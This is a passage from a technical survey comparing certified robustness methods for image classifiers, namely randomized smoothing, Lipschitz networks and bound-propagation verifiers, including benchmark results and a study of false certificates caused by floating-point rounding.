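Differences in protocol affect the exact size of the 15-point gap but come nowhere near explaining it. Most of the smoothing figures come from 500 or 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of around 2 points, whereas a Lipschitz network can easily certify all 50,000 validation images. Both sides also report the best configuration for each radius, which means training another network for LipNeXt but only changing σ for one-step denoising. The denoising methods can use pretrained classifiers, which a Lipschitz network cannot do because standard classifiers don't satisfy its constraint.

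Larger models alone are unlikely to close the gap soon. In the experiments above, each doubling of the parameter count added 1 to 2 points at radius 1.0. At that rate, LipNeXt would need about 8 to 11 more doublings to reach the ResNet-50's 37%.

Smoothing also imposes a Lipschitz constraint, on the Φ⁻¹ scale, so functions with a limited slope can evidently do much better on ImageNet than LipNeXt does. They are hard to find among networks in which every layer must satisfy the limit.

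The difference is smaller on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt, with 512 million parameters and generated training images, has a clean accuracy of 92.7% and certified accuracies of 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at radius 0.42. One-step denoising certified 63.8% at the larger radius of 0.5, without outside data.

### Is a 0.1% error rate too high?

Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses even if fewer than 0.1% of its certificates are false, because those uses require absolute guarantees. They acknowledge that the rate can be lowered, but say that this requires a significantly larger number of noisy copies.

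The increase is modest, because the number of draws grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Certifying a radius of 3σ from a unanimous vote takes about 5,100 draws at α = 0.001 and 15,300 at α = 10⁻⁹. At α = 10⁻⁹, a system that certifies a million inputs a day would issue at most one false certificate every 1,000 days on average. Few safety-critical components have a failure rate that low. The stronger objection is that smoothing needs thousands of runs even at α = 0.001.

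Rounding errors can also make deterministic certificates false. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified Lipschitz certifier. On three ordinary networks, a search found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, and none for test images at the usual radii of 0.14 to 0.3.

Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 at radius 0.3. At least 24 of these certificates were false. The same manipulation produced at least 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those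 issued. Someone who supplies a network could use this manipulation to make it look more robust than it is. It would not work against smoothing with correctly generated noise, because smoothing treats the network's rounding as part of f.

Murray solves the problem by bounding the rounding error separately and requiring the margin to cover it as well. The check takes milliseconds, but so far it applies only to networks of fully connected layers. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

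Software errors are another risk. Some programs estimate a layer's constant with a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a published certifier, because of flaws, certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share of the images.

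### Both certificates on the same network

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, applied both deterministic and smoothing certificates to the same network, because comparisons between different networks can't show how much of a gap is due to the certificate. The network performed semantic segmentation, which assigns each pixel a class such as "road" or "pedestrian". The researchers measured the share of pixels guaranteed to stay correct under any attack of a given ℓ2 size.

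For this task, the Lipschitz constant limits the total change in all the pixels' scores, so an attack that changes one pixel's score has less change left for the others. If changing any single pixel's class takes a perturbation of at least r, an attack of size ε can change at most (ε/r)² pixels. With r = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 pixels, or about 1% of a 1,024 × 1,024 image. When the pixels have different radii, the worst attack changes the least robust ones first, so the program sorts the pixels by radius and counts how many an attack of size ε could change.

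On photographs of pets, with ε = 0.1, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz bound did on the same network. With that many copies, smoothing was about 2,000 times slower per image than the Lipschitz bound.

Smoothing did better with its own unconstrained network. The following results are for street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset.

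| Attack size | Method | Runs | Time per image | Certified pixel accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | Lipschitz | 1 | 0.1 s | 81.8% |
| 0.10 | Smoothing | 60 | 60 s | 53.5% |
| 0.10 | Smoothing | 80 | 62 s | 83.1% |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 0.1 s | 77.3% |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 60 | 60 s | 38.9% |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 120 | 63 s | 84.8% |

With 80 to 120 runs, smoothing overtakes the Lipschitz network but takes about 600 times as long. Most of that time probably goes to the statistical tests for a million pixels, since doubling the number of runs hardly changes the total time.

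The smoothing method in this study certifies each pixel as if the attacker could use the whole budget against it, even though all the pixels share one budget. A later smoothing method does better by using the fact that each output depends mostly on nearby pixels, but Massena and colleagues leave it out of the comparison because it takes 1,204 seconds per image. They consider Lipschitz networks best when time is short and smoothing best when computation is plentiful.

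### Bound propagation and the ℓ∞ norm

The conservative verifiers of 2018, which bound each layer's outputs in turn, have also improved. They suit the ℓ∞ norm because its ball is a box. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which a linear layer with weights W maps a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε to a box with centre W·x₀ and half-widths equal to ε times the row sums of |W|. Errors still build up from layer to layer, and Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that these errors often leave the final bounds too loose to be conclusive.

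The leading tools therefore add a search. When the bounds are inconclusive, the tools split an undecided ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases and bound each separately, repeating this as needed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools of this kind, running on graphics cards, again performed best. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, and the runner-up 3,108.

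The competition report also gives results for networks trained to be easy to verify. The table shows the best certified accuracy for each ℓ∞ radius. TinyImageNet has 64 × 64 images in 200 classes.

| Dataset and radius | Clean | Certified | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
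| TinyImageNet, 1 grey level | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Smoothing is still competitive on CIFAR-10 at two grey levels, where a SmoothAdv network reached 68.2% certified accuracy in 2019. Bound propagation has a clear advantage at eight levels, because smoothing would have to certify an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The consistency-trained network described earlier reached only 27.0% at the smaller radius of 1.5.

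Verification time limits further progress. A wider CIFAR-10 network for perturbations of two grey levels had a higher clean accuracy, 85.4%, but the verifier certified only 60.3% of the test images and left 14.3% undecided. Ladner and colleagues include a 138-million-parameter ImageNet network among the competition's benchmarks, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers.

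### Rankings in late 2026

Papers from October 2026 still rank smoothing at or near the top for the ℓ2 norm. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rank smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the state of the art and call Cohen et al.'s radius the strongest known. They say smoothing needs too many runs of the network for real-time use, while Lipschitz networks lose clean accuracy and can't build on standard pretrained classifiers. They also credit smoothing with state-of-the-art ℓ∞ results through conversion from ℓ2, but the CIFAR-10 figures at eight grey levels don't support that claim for certified defences in general.

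Brau and colleagues prefer Lipschitz networks because these networks provide a guarantee with the least computation of any known method. In their overview, they count smoothing as only partial certification because its guarantees are probabilistic.

Zhang and colleagues propose to avoid both drawbacks by leaving the classifier unchanged and rejecting suspicious inputs. A small perturbation that changes the answer can move the input only slightly past the decision boundary, so the new class must have a small margin. The system therefore rejects inputs with small margins. With a valid Lipschitz constant, this provably catches every successful attack up to a chosen size. Ordinary networks have no useful constant, so the method estimates one near each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, it rejected every tested attack within the chosen size, but only 62% to 82% of those rejections came with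 a proof.
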